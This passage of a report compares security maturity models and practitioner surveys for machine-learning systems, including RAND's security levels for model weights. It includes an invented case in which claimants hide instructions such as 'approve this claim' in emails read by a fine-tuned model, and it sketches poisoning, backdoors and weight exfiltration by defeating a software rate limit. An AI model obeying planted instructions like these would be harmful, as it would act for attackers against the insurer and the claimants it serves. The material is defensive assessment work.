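| Runtime Monitoring | Look for unusual errors in a model's output | Log what an agent does |
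| Incident Response | Retrain a poisoned model | Disable an agent that an attacker controls |

Judging by the capabilities' names, only Model Lifecycle is mainly about building models. If UltraViolet had divided its 64 activities evenly among the capabilities, Model Lifecycle would contain about six. Other capabilities, particularly Data Governance and Security Assurance, might include several more activities related to building models. But the two areas UltraViolet highlights in its findings, coding assistants and agent identity, mostly concern the use of AI. The catalogue may give more space to using AI than to building it, but the evidence for this is weak.

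The balance matters because none of the three ratings means "not applicable". If 16 of the 64 activities concerned training, and UltraViolet marked them all as unobserved at a hospital that uses only rented models, the hospital could score at most 75 per cent. A bank that trains its own fraud model could get the same score by establishing the other 48 activities and ignoring those 16, even though this would leave its training data and weights unprotected.

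## Models that prescribe levels for machine-learning security

A prescriptive model has levels fixed in advance, so it doesn't need a data pool, and a company can use it even if no other company has. Since 2023, researchers and industry bodies have written several such models for AI. Two of them are based on SAMM, the prescriptive model for conventional software.

### How SAMM works

Volunteers maintain SAMM as part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The model has five business functions: Governance, Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations. Each function has three practices, and each practice has two streams. Each stream is a sequence of three activities, one at each maturity level, which makes 90 activities in total. Activities at lower levels are usually easier and less formal. In the Secure Build practice, for example, a company at level 3 stops building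 a release when its tools find vulnerabilities in it.

Assessors ask multiple-choice questions about the activities and average the answers within each practice. OWASP's *Step 2* advises them to collect evidence only when they need to be certain of the scores. Since version 2, SAMM has measured the quality of an activity as well as how widely a company carries it out. Users often ask whether they can mark an activity "not applicable". OWASP accepts that supplier security may seem irrelevant to a company that outsources nothing, but encourages the company to prepare for the future.

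BSIMM's three levels mainly reflect how many firms do an activity, whereas OWASP SAMM's reflect a judgment of how advanced the activity is. When SAMM's maintainers mapped the two models, they matched BSIMM's activities to whole SAMM streams and did not try to match the levels.

SAMM's maintainers now also publish data on what companies do. OWASP's *Benchmark Report* covers 30 assessments with an average score of 1.44 out of 3. Operations scored highest, at 1.81, and Verification lowest, at 1.12. Most of the assessments came from large multinational companies, and OWASP doubts that 30 companies chosen at random would score as high. Outside assessors gave higher scores than companies gave themselves, which surprised the maintainers. But outsiders carried out more than 80 per cent of the assessments, which leaves at most five self-assessments, too few for a reliable comparison.

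OWASP also warns that an average score can hide a serious gap. Practices that score 0, 3 and 3 average 2, which looks respectable even if the zero is for something essential. OWASP's second warning is that a company with a low score can raise it quickly by writing a policy or putting together a training course, with little effect on its security. Any model that publishes its requirements in advance has this second problem.

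### MLSMM: three levels for each defence

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) adapts SAMM to machine learning. It takes 19 practices from the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and arranges them under the nine development stages that Amershi and colleagues identified at Microsoft. Each practice has three levels, which the table shows for two practices in the training stage. Model hardening means making a model more resistant to attack, and an ensemble is a group of models that produce an answer together, for example by voting.

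| Level | Model hardening | Ensemble methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers apply simple defences as best they can | Developers use a simple ensemble, with no security purpose in mind |
| 2 | The organisation hardens every model in a standard way | The organisation adds or removes ensembles in response to specific threats |
| 3 | Hardening is part of the training process by design | The organisation keeps reshuffling its ensembles so that attackers learn less from them |

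A bank is at level 1 if one of its data scientists reads about an evasion attack and adds some adversarial examples to the next round of training. It reaches level 2 when it reports on a questionnaire that it does this for all its models, and level 3 when hardening is a planned step in training rather than a response to particular events.

These levels measure how consistently the bank hardens its models, not how well those models resist attack. A bank could reach level 3 by building a weak defence into every model, but might stay at level 1 if it protected its one important model very well in response to an attack. On the ensemble levels, a company gets level 1 even if it chose its ensemble purely for accuracy, and removing an ensemble can count towards level 2 if a threat analysis recommended it.

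Jedrzejewski and colleagues presented MLSMM as an early idea. They planned to add practices from outside ATLAS, create a questionnaire to gather evidence, and ask industry partners whether the model was useful and usable. They had done none of this when they published the model, so its levels rested on the judgement of three researchers. ATLAS has since grown to at least 32 mitigations, so the original 19 practices no longer cover all of them.

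### The OWASP AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP's own adaptation of SAMM, the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), came out in August 2025, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026). In *AI Inside*, Meucci (2025) lists himself as AIMA's leader and as chief executive of Synapsed.ai. AIMA keeps SAMM's five business functions and adds three domains. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* describes all eight.

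| Domain | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Principles | Ethics, effects on society, transparency, fairness | New |
| Governance | Strategy, policy, staff education | SAMM |
| Data Management | Data quality, accountability, training data | New |
| Privacy | Collecting little data, using it only for its stated purpose, giving users control | New |
| Design | Threat assessment, security architecture, security requirements | SAMM |
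| Implementation | Secure building and deployment, fixing defects | SAMM |
| Verification | Security tests, tests against requirements, architecture reviews | SAMM |
| Operations | Handling incidents and events, day-to-day management | SAMM |

Two of the new domains, Responsible AI Principles and Privacy, cover much more than protection against attackers. A company could therefore improve its AIMA results substantially by checking its models for bias, without making them harder to attack.

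Each domain has two streams. "Create & Promote" covers introducing a practice, and "Measure & Improve" covers checking the results and acting on them. The model has three levels above a starting level of 0. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes level 1 as ad hoc awareness and level 3 as fully integrated processes that the organisation keeps improving.

The questionnaire consists of yes-or-no questions. An organisation reaches a level in a practice only if it answers yes to every question at that level and below. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, its level gets a plus, as in "1+". In a lightweight assessment, assessors rely on interviews and documents and verify little. In a detailed one, they look for proof, such as training records or model evaluation reports, and collect figures on how well each practice works.

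Tripwire warns that no single team can be responsible for the whole assessment, because the questions range from ethics to engineering. It also points out that tools for testing bias and defending against adversarial attacks are less developed than ordinary security tools. Assessors may therefore have to rely mostly on people's opinions in the areas where AI differs most from other software.

### One firm under two models

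Rowan is an invented firm with 60 employees that makes software for travel insurers. It downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tunes it on old customer emails to draft replies to claims. Claimants might hide instructions in their emails, such as "approve this claim", so every round of training includes emails with hidden instructions, each paired with a reply that ignores them. Rowan planned this step from the start. It tried a few attacks on its first version. The attacks failed, and Rowan hasn't tested the defence since.

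Under MLSMM, Rowan is at level 3 for model hardening, because hardening is a planned part of training every model.

AIMA has no separate practice for hardening, so an assessor might consider it under secure building. The questions below are invented, but they follow AIMA's format. Those in the "Create & Promote" column correspond to MLSMM's three hardening levels.

| Level | Create & Promote | Rowan | Measure & Improve | Rowan |
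|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you train any model to resist hidden instructions? | Yes | Have you tested whether this works? | Yes |
| 2 | Do you do this for every model? | Yes | Do you record how often attacks succeed against each version? | No |
| 3 | Is it a planned part of training? | Yes | Do you change the training when more attacks succeed? | No |

Rowan answers yes to both questions at level 1 and to one at level 2, so it scores 1+ under AIMA. The same work gets level 3 under MLSMM, partly because MLSMM doesn't assess whether the hardening succeeds, and partly because AIMA doesn't let a yes at level 3 make up for a no at level 2. If the assessor averaged the two streams at each level and added the results, as in SAMM, Rowan would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. AIMA's real questions may be easier or harder than these, but any unmet requirement at level 2 would keep Rowan at 1+.

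The models also differ in what they cover. Rowan has never checked whether its drafts are as good for claimants who write poor English, or whether it is allowed to use old emails for training. It would therefore be at level 0 in AIMA for fairness and for purpose limitation. MLSMM probably covers neither, since its practices come from a list of defences against attackers. Rowan would get a lower rating in MLSMM for having no ensemble, though that may be a reasonable choice for a small firm. Ensembles aren't among the subjects of AIMA's domains.

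A manager following MLSMM might therefore start experimenting with ensembles, while one following AIMA would start recording how often attacks succeed. Recording attack success would be a better use of Rowan's time, because the firm doesn't know whether its main defence still works.

Neither result would reveal much about the model Rowan downloaded. MLSMM has stages for collecting, cleaning and labelling data, but Rowan can apply them only to its own emails. Rowan could rate well at all three and still release a product with a backdoor from the downloaded model's original training.

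### The Cloud Security Alliance's model

Most companies are in Rowan's position or depend even more on suppliers, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) is designed for them. It rates the security programme that protects a company's use of AI, but not individual AI projects or the security team's own use of AI. The Alliance assumes the company already has an ordinary security programme. The model has twelve categories in three domains.

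| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; Organization Management; IAM (identity and access management); Security Monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure Security and Resilience; Model Security; Application Security; Data Security |
| Procedural | Risk & Provider Assessment and Management; AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain Security; Privacy, Compliance and Audit; Incident Response |

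Model Security includes checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, so an assessor would ask Rowan about its download. Data Security covers managing training data and detecting poisoning, and Infrastructure Security covers the computers used for training. But most of the categories concern how a company selects, connects and supervises AI.

The Alliance adapted its five levels (Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient) from the Capability Maturity Model. At level 1 a company has no AI-specific capabilities, so there is nothing to measure. For each higher level, every category has one to three "control objectives", or 48 to 144 in all. The Alliance chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next. Meeting one suggests that a company is near that level but doesn't prove it. A companion document gives the reasoning behind each objective and the evidence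 an assessor should examine. The Alliance could test that reasoning by checking whether companies that meet an objective have the other capabilities expected at that level.

Each objective is also labeled with the types of deployment it applies to: models a company runs itself, models it uses through a cloud platform, and models it uses through a provider's interface or as part of a product. A company that only rents models can ignore the objectives for self-hosting, so it isn't scored on work it doesn't do. But the labels are based on where a model runs and don't show who trained it. Rowan and a firm that ran the same model unchanged, with no training data to protect, would both count as self-hosted.

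In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026), the Alliance's chief analyst, reported that a public review of the model's structure drew more than 600 comments and suggestions, and credited reviewers with several changes, including the deployment labels. The public had not yet reviewed the control objectives when the model was released in May 2026, so the comments lend some support to the twelve categories but not to the requirements that determine a company's level. The Alliance also lets companies replace an objective with one that suits them better. This is sensible for planning, but it means that two companies at level 3 may have met different requirements.

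The Alliance advises against aiming for level 5 everywhere, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It suggests levels 3 to 4 in the Foundational and Structural domains for many large companies and levels 2 to 3 for smaller ones. A second OWASP model, from June 2026, bases the target level on the AI a company runs. Cycode describes it as a grid of nine tiers of AI adoption and five levels of governance, in which some combinations with governance below level 3 are unfit to deploy.

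### The SANS model

*SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) describes a model with five stages and three pillars from the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. The pillars are Protect (securing AI), Utilize (using AI for defence) and Govern (policy and oversight). The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has five questions on each pillar, scored from 0 to 5. For example, a company scores 2 on adversarial testing if its ordinary penetration tests cover AI systems but not in depth, and 4 if it has a team dedicated to attacking them and also runs automated tests.

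A company that can't point to a document, policy or metric should score itself no higher than 2 on a question. SANS Institute (2026) argues that a 30-person company with evidence for Stage 2 is more secure than a large one that claims Stage 3 without evidence. The rule should discourage exaggeration. However, in a self-assessment the company also judges its own evidence, and a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

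Two further rules limit the overall stage. It can be at most one above the Govern pillar and at most one above the lowest pillar. Since Govern is itself a pillar, the limit based on the lowest pillar is always at least as strict, and the Govern rule adds nothing. Suppose a company scores 5 for Protect, 1 for Utilize and 5 for Govern. With the default weights of 35, 30 and 35 per cent, its average is

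0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.8,

but its overall stage can't exceed 2. The company protects its AI extremely well and ends up near the bottom because it makes little use of AI in its own defence. The overall stage is therefore a poor guide to how well a company protects a machine-learning system, and the Protect score is more useful.

### The zero-trust model

*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) extends the zero-trust maturity model of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to AI agents. Zero trust is the principle that a network should verify every request, even one from inside. CISA's model has four levels, from Traditional to Optimal, and mainly covers who may access which resources. An agent with legitimate access can still do something harmful, so the paper adds controls on an agent's actions, bringing the total to 41 functions.

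They also gave organisations a way to decide which actions need special control. An organisation rates each action on seven factors, such as how hard it is to reverse and how much it affects. The action is high-risk if at least two ratings are high. For an agent in a factory, closing a coolant valve gets four high ratings, so a person should approve it first. The threshold of two is a working rule that was not derived from data.

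Mok and colleagues discussed drafts with eleven security experts in six monthly meetings, but one person extracted the requirements and assigned them to the model's parts. They then compared the finished model with 38 case studies from MITRE ATLAS. CISA's model had no directly relevant control for 59.7 per cent of the attack stages in those cases, and the new model covered about three-quarters of those stages. This shows that the functions address real attacks, but not that an organisation at the Optimal level would have stopped them. Naik and colleagues note that no organisation has yet applied the model.

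### Prescription and description

The main advantage of prescription is that experts can include a practice nobody follows yet. If researchers find a new way to plant a backdoor and a test that detects it, a prescriptive model can require the test immediately, and at level 1 if its experts think it urgent. BSIMM's assessors would have to wait until a firm started using the test, which would then enter at level 3, where a manager might mistake it for an optional extra.

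The experts behind these models may be wrong, and none of the five models covered here comes with evidence that organisations at higher levels suffer fewer successful attacks. Cochran says that practitioners tried the SANS model in field assessments and that a panel reviewed it, but Naik and colleagues found no peer-reviewed validation of its evidence-based scoring. Expert review can catch omissions and confusing wording, but it can't establish that an organisation at level 3 is safer than one at level 2.

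The experts also disagree with one another. A third of the SANS model covers the use of AI for defence, while the Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves the subject out. SANS combines its pillars into one overall stage, while Mok and colleagues report each pillar separately. Some of these differences reflect different purposes. Even so, a company's position, like Rowan's, depends heavily on which model it picks.

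Descriptive models have the advantage of showing what companies can manage in practice. Two-thirds of the firms in BSIMM's sixteenth edition require code review for all projects, so a manager can't easily dismiss the practice as unrealistic. Experts who work without such data may ask for too much. For example, SAMM's level 3 requires organisations to stop a build when tools find vulnerabilities, but OWASP's benchmark report found that many hesitate to do so. One likely reason is that replacing one faulty component can force a long series of other changes.

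But common practice may be poor. The benchmark report also found that few organisations adjust their code scanners to reduce false alarms, so developers can get more warnings than they can handle. A company that leaves its scanner on the default settings is therefore typical but still badly protected. The danger is greater in machine learning because the practices are newer. If only five of 100 companies check their training data for poisoning, a company that doesn't will look normal on its scorecard.

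This objection to description is currently the more serious one for machine-learning security. BSIMM has no activity that mentions training data, and the AISec Study covers only ten organisations, so there is little good practice to count. A company is better off starting from a list based on known attacks, such as MLSMM's, and treating the levels as guesses about what to do next. Cycode proposes awarding a level only when a named person can produce proof within one business day, which would make a prescriptive model's results more reliable as data. Cycode sells software that generates such proof, but the rule would work without it.

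Researchers could also test the levels directly by rating 30 companies on MLSMM's model hardening and then running the same attacks against a model from each. If the models from level 3 companies resisted no better than those from level 1 companies, the levels would need to change, perhaps to include a requirement to measure how often attacks succeed.

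## What surveys and interviews of practitioners show

Several studies have asked practitioners how they protect machine-learning systems, without scoring the answers against a maturity model. These answers can be used to check the findings of BSIMM and the AISec Study. They also show how much results can depend on who answers and how researchers word the questions.

### Few defences in the early studies

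For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer about their defences, and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

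These 22 organisations may still have had some protection, because the paper also makes the weaker statement that they lacked "the right tools". But the results should have been better than average, because 10 of the organisations in the sample were in cybersecurity, 12 more were in other security-sensitive fields, and none were startups.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks because large companies had published them. One organisation that rented its machine learning expected the provider to make it robust. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do most harm, ten organisations chose data poisoning. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although 26 of the 28 organisations relied on other companies' toolkits or services.

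Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each to find out why defences against attacks on machine-learning models were missing. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and nobody monitored models for attacks.

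Part of the explanation was that nobody had asked participants to defend against the attacks, which clients and managers seldom mentioned. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing instead. Deadlines and budgets left little room for extra work, and some defences make a model less accurate, which one participant thought a bank would never accept. Participants said they would look for a ready-made package, but none knew of one.

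Responsibility was also unclear. A data scientist in banking said they had never worked on a project with the security team but expected that team to stop any attack. The security analysts in the earlier study relied on the people who wrote the libraries. An assessor who interviewed only one side could easily conclude that the other was dealing with the problem.

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not try to measure how common each problem was. Their finding that 20 of 21 participants had no defence is therefore not an estimate for the industry.

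Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, reached more people with an anonymous 32-question questionnaire, completed by 139 practitioners. One question listed seven approaches to securing AI, including documentation, security testing and incident response. The averages published for two groups of respondents imply an overall average of about 2.9 approaches. This average doesn't contradict the interviews, because respondents could tick documentation and incident response even if their organisation had no defence specific to machine learning. The study doesn't report the share of organisations using each approach.

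The questionnaire also asked whether anyone had got round the respondent's AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent) said yes, but only five (3.6 per cent) described an attack specific to machine learning. Three described evasion, though two of them doubted it was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. In one case, a partner company's employees feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data. Attacks may have been rare partly because fewer than half of the respondents had models in production.

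Some organisations may have good reasons for lacking a particular defence. Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. A follow-up survey of 271 practitioners partly supports them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found that companies often restrict access to their data and models, and that academic researchers tend to assume attackers have more access than they usually do. Even so, all six of the attacks they examined were possible in practice. Restricting outsiders' access also wouldn't have stopped the resentful labellers, who had legitimate access to the data.

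### The position in 2026

The main surveys from 2026 show where organisations now get their protection and which parts of their AI systems they leave unprotected. Their questions differ from those in these earlier studies, so the results can't be used to measure how far the use of defences has grown since then.

Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser published the *AI Security Decisions Report* in September 2026, with answers from over 300 security professionals. Zeltser explained in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* that the survey had ten questions, took about five minutes and was open to anyone whose job included securing AI.

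Zeltser was surprised to find that organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, then controls developed in-house, and products made specifically for AI security came last. Many firms seem to be extending their existing security work to AI, though the finding doesn't show that this is sufficient. The pattern fits Black Duck's decision to keep AI inside BSIMM's general model.

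Survey respondents also reported which assets had a control set up specifically for them. Three parts of AI agents were the least likely to have one: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data passing through the agent while it runs, and the identity under which the agent acts. Respondents also named the last two most often as their top worries. The AISec Study also found a wide gap in agent identity, and this survey supports that finding with a much larger sample.

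The two studies agree less about AI-assisted coding. UltraViolet put coding assistants among the widest gaps it found, but hardly any of Yu and Zeltser's respondents named AI-generated code as their main worry. AI-generated code was the AI asset they most often reported having, and fewer than half of the organisations with it had a dedicated control for it. Respondents may trust their ordinary code scanners to catch its flaws or, as Zeltser suggests, may not have thought much about it.

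The head of security was primarily accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight reported shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable. Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose head of security was accountable. However, the undecided group had only about 40 people, and an organisation that neglects AI security might well fail both to appoint an owner and to set up controls. The summary recommends Yu and Zeltser's own framework, the AI Defense Matrix, for finding gaps.

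IANS Research's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, based on responses from 113 heads of security, reports that only 29 per cent of organisations have tested the security of their AI.

The SANS Institute, which also publishes a maturity model, surveyed 536 IT and security practitioners whose organisations were using AI or planning to. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 36 per cent had a formal programme for managing AI risk, up from 35 per cent in 2025. Over the same year, the share using AI in their cybersecurity rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The most common complaint about governance, made by 63 per cent, was that practitioners couldn't see where their organisation used AI models or what those models exposed.

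Much of the SANS (2026) survey concerns the use of AI for defence, so it has little on protecting training data or weights. It lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Wiz, and many of the 14 sell security products.

### Leaders and practitioners

SANS also gave a separate questionnaire to 57 senior security leaders. When asked an identically worded question, 50 per cent of leaders and 36 per cent of practitioners said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme. Bromiley calls the gap "a real perception difference".

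The question was worded identically for both groups, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. But SANS sampled the groups separately, so the leaders and practitioners mostly or entirely describe different organisations. Suppose 60 per cent of large companies and 30 per cent of small ones have a formal programme. If two-thirds of the leaders came from large companies, 50 per cent of leaders would report a programme. If only a fifth of the practitioners came from large companies, 36 per cent of practitioners would report one. Company size would then account for the whole gap, even if leaders and practitioners at the same company always agreed.

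The small number of leaders also makes the size of the gap uncertain. If both groups were random samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 57 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 536) = 0.14 ± 0.136,

or from about 0 to 28 percentage points. The true interval is slightly wider, because at least one leader must have skipped the question (no whole number out of 57 rounds to 50 per cent).

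A real difference in perception is still plausible. A leader who has signed a policy may call it a formal programme, while an engineer who has never had to follow it may not. The engineer could be wrong, for instance if the legal department runs a programme that security staff never see. The survey can't show which group is more accurate.

The safest approach for a maturity assessment is to ask a leader and a practitioner in the same organisation the same question and record both answers. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people in both roles but published a single answer for each organisation, so readers can't tell how often the two disagreed. The AISec Study interviewed only leaders, which probably made some of its ten organisations look better governed than their staff would have reported, if the SANS gap reflects a real difference in perception.

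Because data scientists and security teams often work apart, an assessor should also interview people from both and ask for records whenever their accounts disagree.

### Errors that interviews can and can't correct

Interviewers can discover misunderstandings by asking follow-up questions. Mink and colleagues learned this way that some participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were thinking of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic artificial data. They also learned that another participant believed an attacker would need to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, although the company let outsiders query its models directly. Grosse and colleagues, who ran a survey, had to accept what respondents reported about their own knowledge, and nine of the attack descriptions they collected were empty or too vague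 to classify.

Researchers can also build error checks into surveys. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most were reading the questions, but some still rated it highly. An assessor could similarly ask about a security activity that doesn't exist.

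Specific questions also help in both surveys and interviews. Lagonsin (2026), in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders published by Cequence Security and a research firm. Ninety-four per cent were confident that their AI agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave agents "least-privilege" access, which limits them to the access they need. At least 61 per cent were therefore confident without having this control. An assessor who asked only the general question in an interview would have heard the same confidence.

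| Source of error | Survey | Assessor-led interview |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent misunderstands a term | Usually goes unnoticed | Follow-up questions can reveal it |
| The answer is vague | The researcher can't ask for more | The assessor can ask for an example |
| The respondent doesn't know what other teams do | Remains, unless several people in the organisation answer | Remains, unless the assessor interviews other teams |
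| The respondent wants to look good | Anonymity may reduce it | May be worse face to face |
| Careful organisations are more likely to take part | Remains | Remains |
| Assessors apply different standards | Little effect on multiple-choice answers | Can change the score |
| Everyone in the organisation is mistaken | Remains | Remains, without records or tests |

People may answer an anonymous survey more frankly than they would answer an assessor. A head of AI might admit on an anonymous form that nobody tests the company's models, but not to an assessor whose report will go to the board. Mink and colleagues promised not to judge participants' answers, a promise that a firm selling maturity scores can hardly make.

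Recruitment can bias both surveys and interviews. Mink and colleagues didn't mention security when they advertised their interviews, so that people interested in it would not be more likely to apply. Yu and Zeltser invited people who already worked on securing AI, which probably left out many organisations where nobody does. BSIMM has a similar bias because participating firms must have a software security group.

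Surveys can reach hundreds of organisations far more cheaply than assessors can. Researchers could combine the two by surveying 500 organisations, then sending assessors to 30 of them, chosen at random, to interview several people and inspect records. If 15 of the 30 had reported testing every new version of a model and the assessors could confirm only nine of those reports, the researchers could roughly estimate how far to discount the survey's figure.

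## Measuring the companies that train the largest models

A thief who copies the weights of a leading general-purpose model gets all of its abilities, including any the developer normally blocks, whereas copying a bank's fraud model lets the thief study that bank's defences. The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, may therefore attract attackers that few banks or hospitals have to plan for, such as foreign intelligence services. BSIMM and the AISec Study would be of limited use to these companies if the two data pools contain no similar firms, or if the similar firms are just as exposed.

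### Frontier developers in the participant lists

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine developers by name: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These nine are a convenient list to compare with the participants.

The parent companies of two of these companies have taken part in BSIMM. Google was among the original nine firms, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *First Data-Based Security Maturity Model Released* (2009), and Synopsys (2018) named Alibaba Group as a participant in the ninth edition. But both assessments will have passed BSIMM's 42-month limit unless the companies renewed them. Google's assessment also took place long before large language models existed.

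For BSIMM15, Black Duck named 52 of the 121 participants, including banks, insurers, chip makers and software companies. None of the nine developers is on the list, but 69 participants were not named. If one developer took part and was as willing to be named as any other firm, it had a 57 per cent chance (69 ÷ 121) of being left off. If three took part, the chance that all three were left off was about 18 per cent. The list is therefore some evidence that few of the nine took part, but very weak evidence about any one of them.

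Black Duck named no participants when it released BSIMM16. The sectors it mentioned include technology and independent software vendors, and a frontier developer could belong to either. UltraViolet Cyber doesn't name its ten organisations either, though a frontier developer might count as an enterprise software company.

Even if a developer took part, the published results would reveal little about it. One firm can change an observation rate in BSIMM16 by at most 0.9 percentage points (1 ÷ 111). If all nine were in the pool, they would make up 8 per cent of it, and the rates would still mainly describe other kinds of company. A developer that bought UltraViolet Cyber's *AISec Program Assessment* would have a similar problem, because the assessment compares each client with the same mixed pool.

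### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), proposes measuring developers differently, with five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers a developer at that level should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | – |
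| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The report covers only the theft of weights, not other attacks such as data poisoning. RAND chose weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model costs less than a cent per thousand words.

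RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers defined five categories of attacker by their resources and skill, then listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. They found evidence that attackers had used most of these methods. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

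RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack method it was meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker but higher for state attackers, so a developer needs defences against those methods only at SL4 or SL5. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers of defence.

Access to the weights is one control that changes between SL3 and SL4. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult. At SL4, every external interface needs specialised hardware, and hardware also limits how fast data can leave. State attackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so at SL4 RAND does not trust software to enforce such a critical limit.

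Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and can be copied at no more than 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take about 231 days, which gives the developer time to notice. If software sets the limit and an intruder raises it to one gigabyte a second, copying takes 33 minutes. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work.

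The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. Each level is clearly defined, but the controls listed for SL4 and SL5 are an informed guess about how to reach those levels. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible to achieve.

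### RAND's 2026 tool

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, covers AI systems of every type. A user answers questions about a system, and the tool recommends controls for it. According to *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the guide, every system needs a set of baseline controls. Further controls apply to the design, development, deployment and operation phases. RAND ranks these by how much risk they could remove, using lists of threats from OWASP and BIML.

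This tool would be more useful than the 2024 levels to a bank with a fraud model, because it covers training data as well as weights. But its ranking isn't tied to a particular class of attacker, and two developers that describe their systems differently may get different advice. The tool is therefore better for planning than for comparing developers.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train, which a researcher can reveal in conversation. It concludes that the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers may already meet them. The top two would require much more disruptive measures, such as shielded rooms and restrictions on researchers' travel.

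### Matching other developers but not stopping the attacker

If common practice corresponds to the lower levels, a developer can do everything its peers do and still be open to attack by a state. Suppose assessors visit six developers and find 30 activities that at least five of them carry out. Larch, an invented developer, carries out all 30, so its scorecard shows no gaps. It encrypts its weights, hires outside testers, requires two people to approve access, and uses software to limit how fast data can leave.

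An intelligence service then finds an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the limit, uses it to raise the limit, and copies the weights in 33 minutes. A hardware limit would have kept the copying slow. But none of the six developers has one, so a list of only what the assessors observed would not include it. An assessor using RAND's levels would have started with the intelligence service and asked what could stop it. Larch would have learned that it was prepared for criminals but not for an intelligence service.

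Doing more activities of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. RAND points out that strong defences against hacking do not make up for a poorly guarded second copy of the weights or an employee who takes bribes.

Similarly, by early 2010, attackers had stolen trade secrets from Google, one of BSIMM's original nine firms, and from other American companies in Operation Aurora, which RAND describes as a targeted phishing campaign. The theft shows that a company that helped set the benchmark could still lose trade secrets to determined attackers. It doesn't show that BSIMM's activities are ineffective, because BSIMM mainly measures how firms build software.

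### What developers disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described protections for its weights against non-state attackers. The protections included limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and controls on the software that staff computers can run. Anthropic also covered weight security in its February 2026 risk report, which has a redacted appendix.

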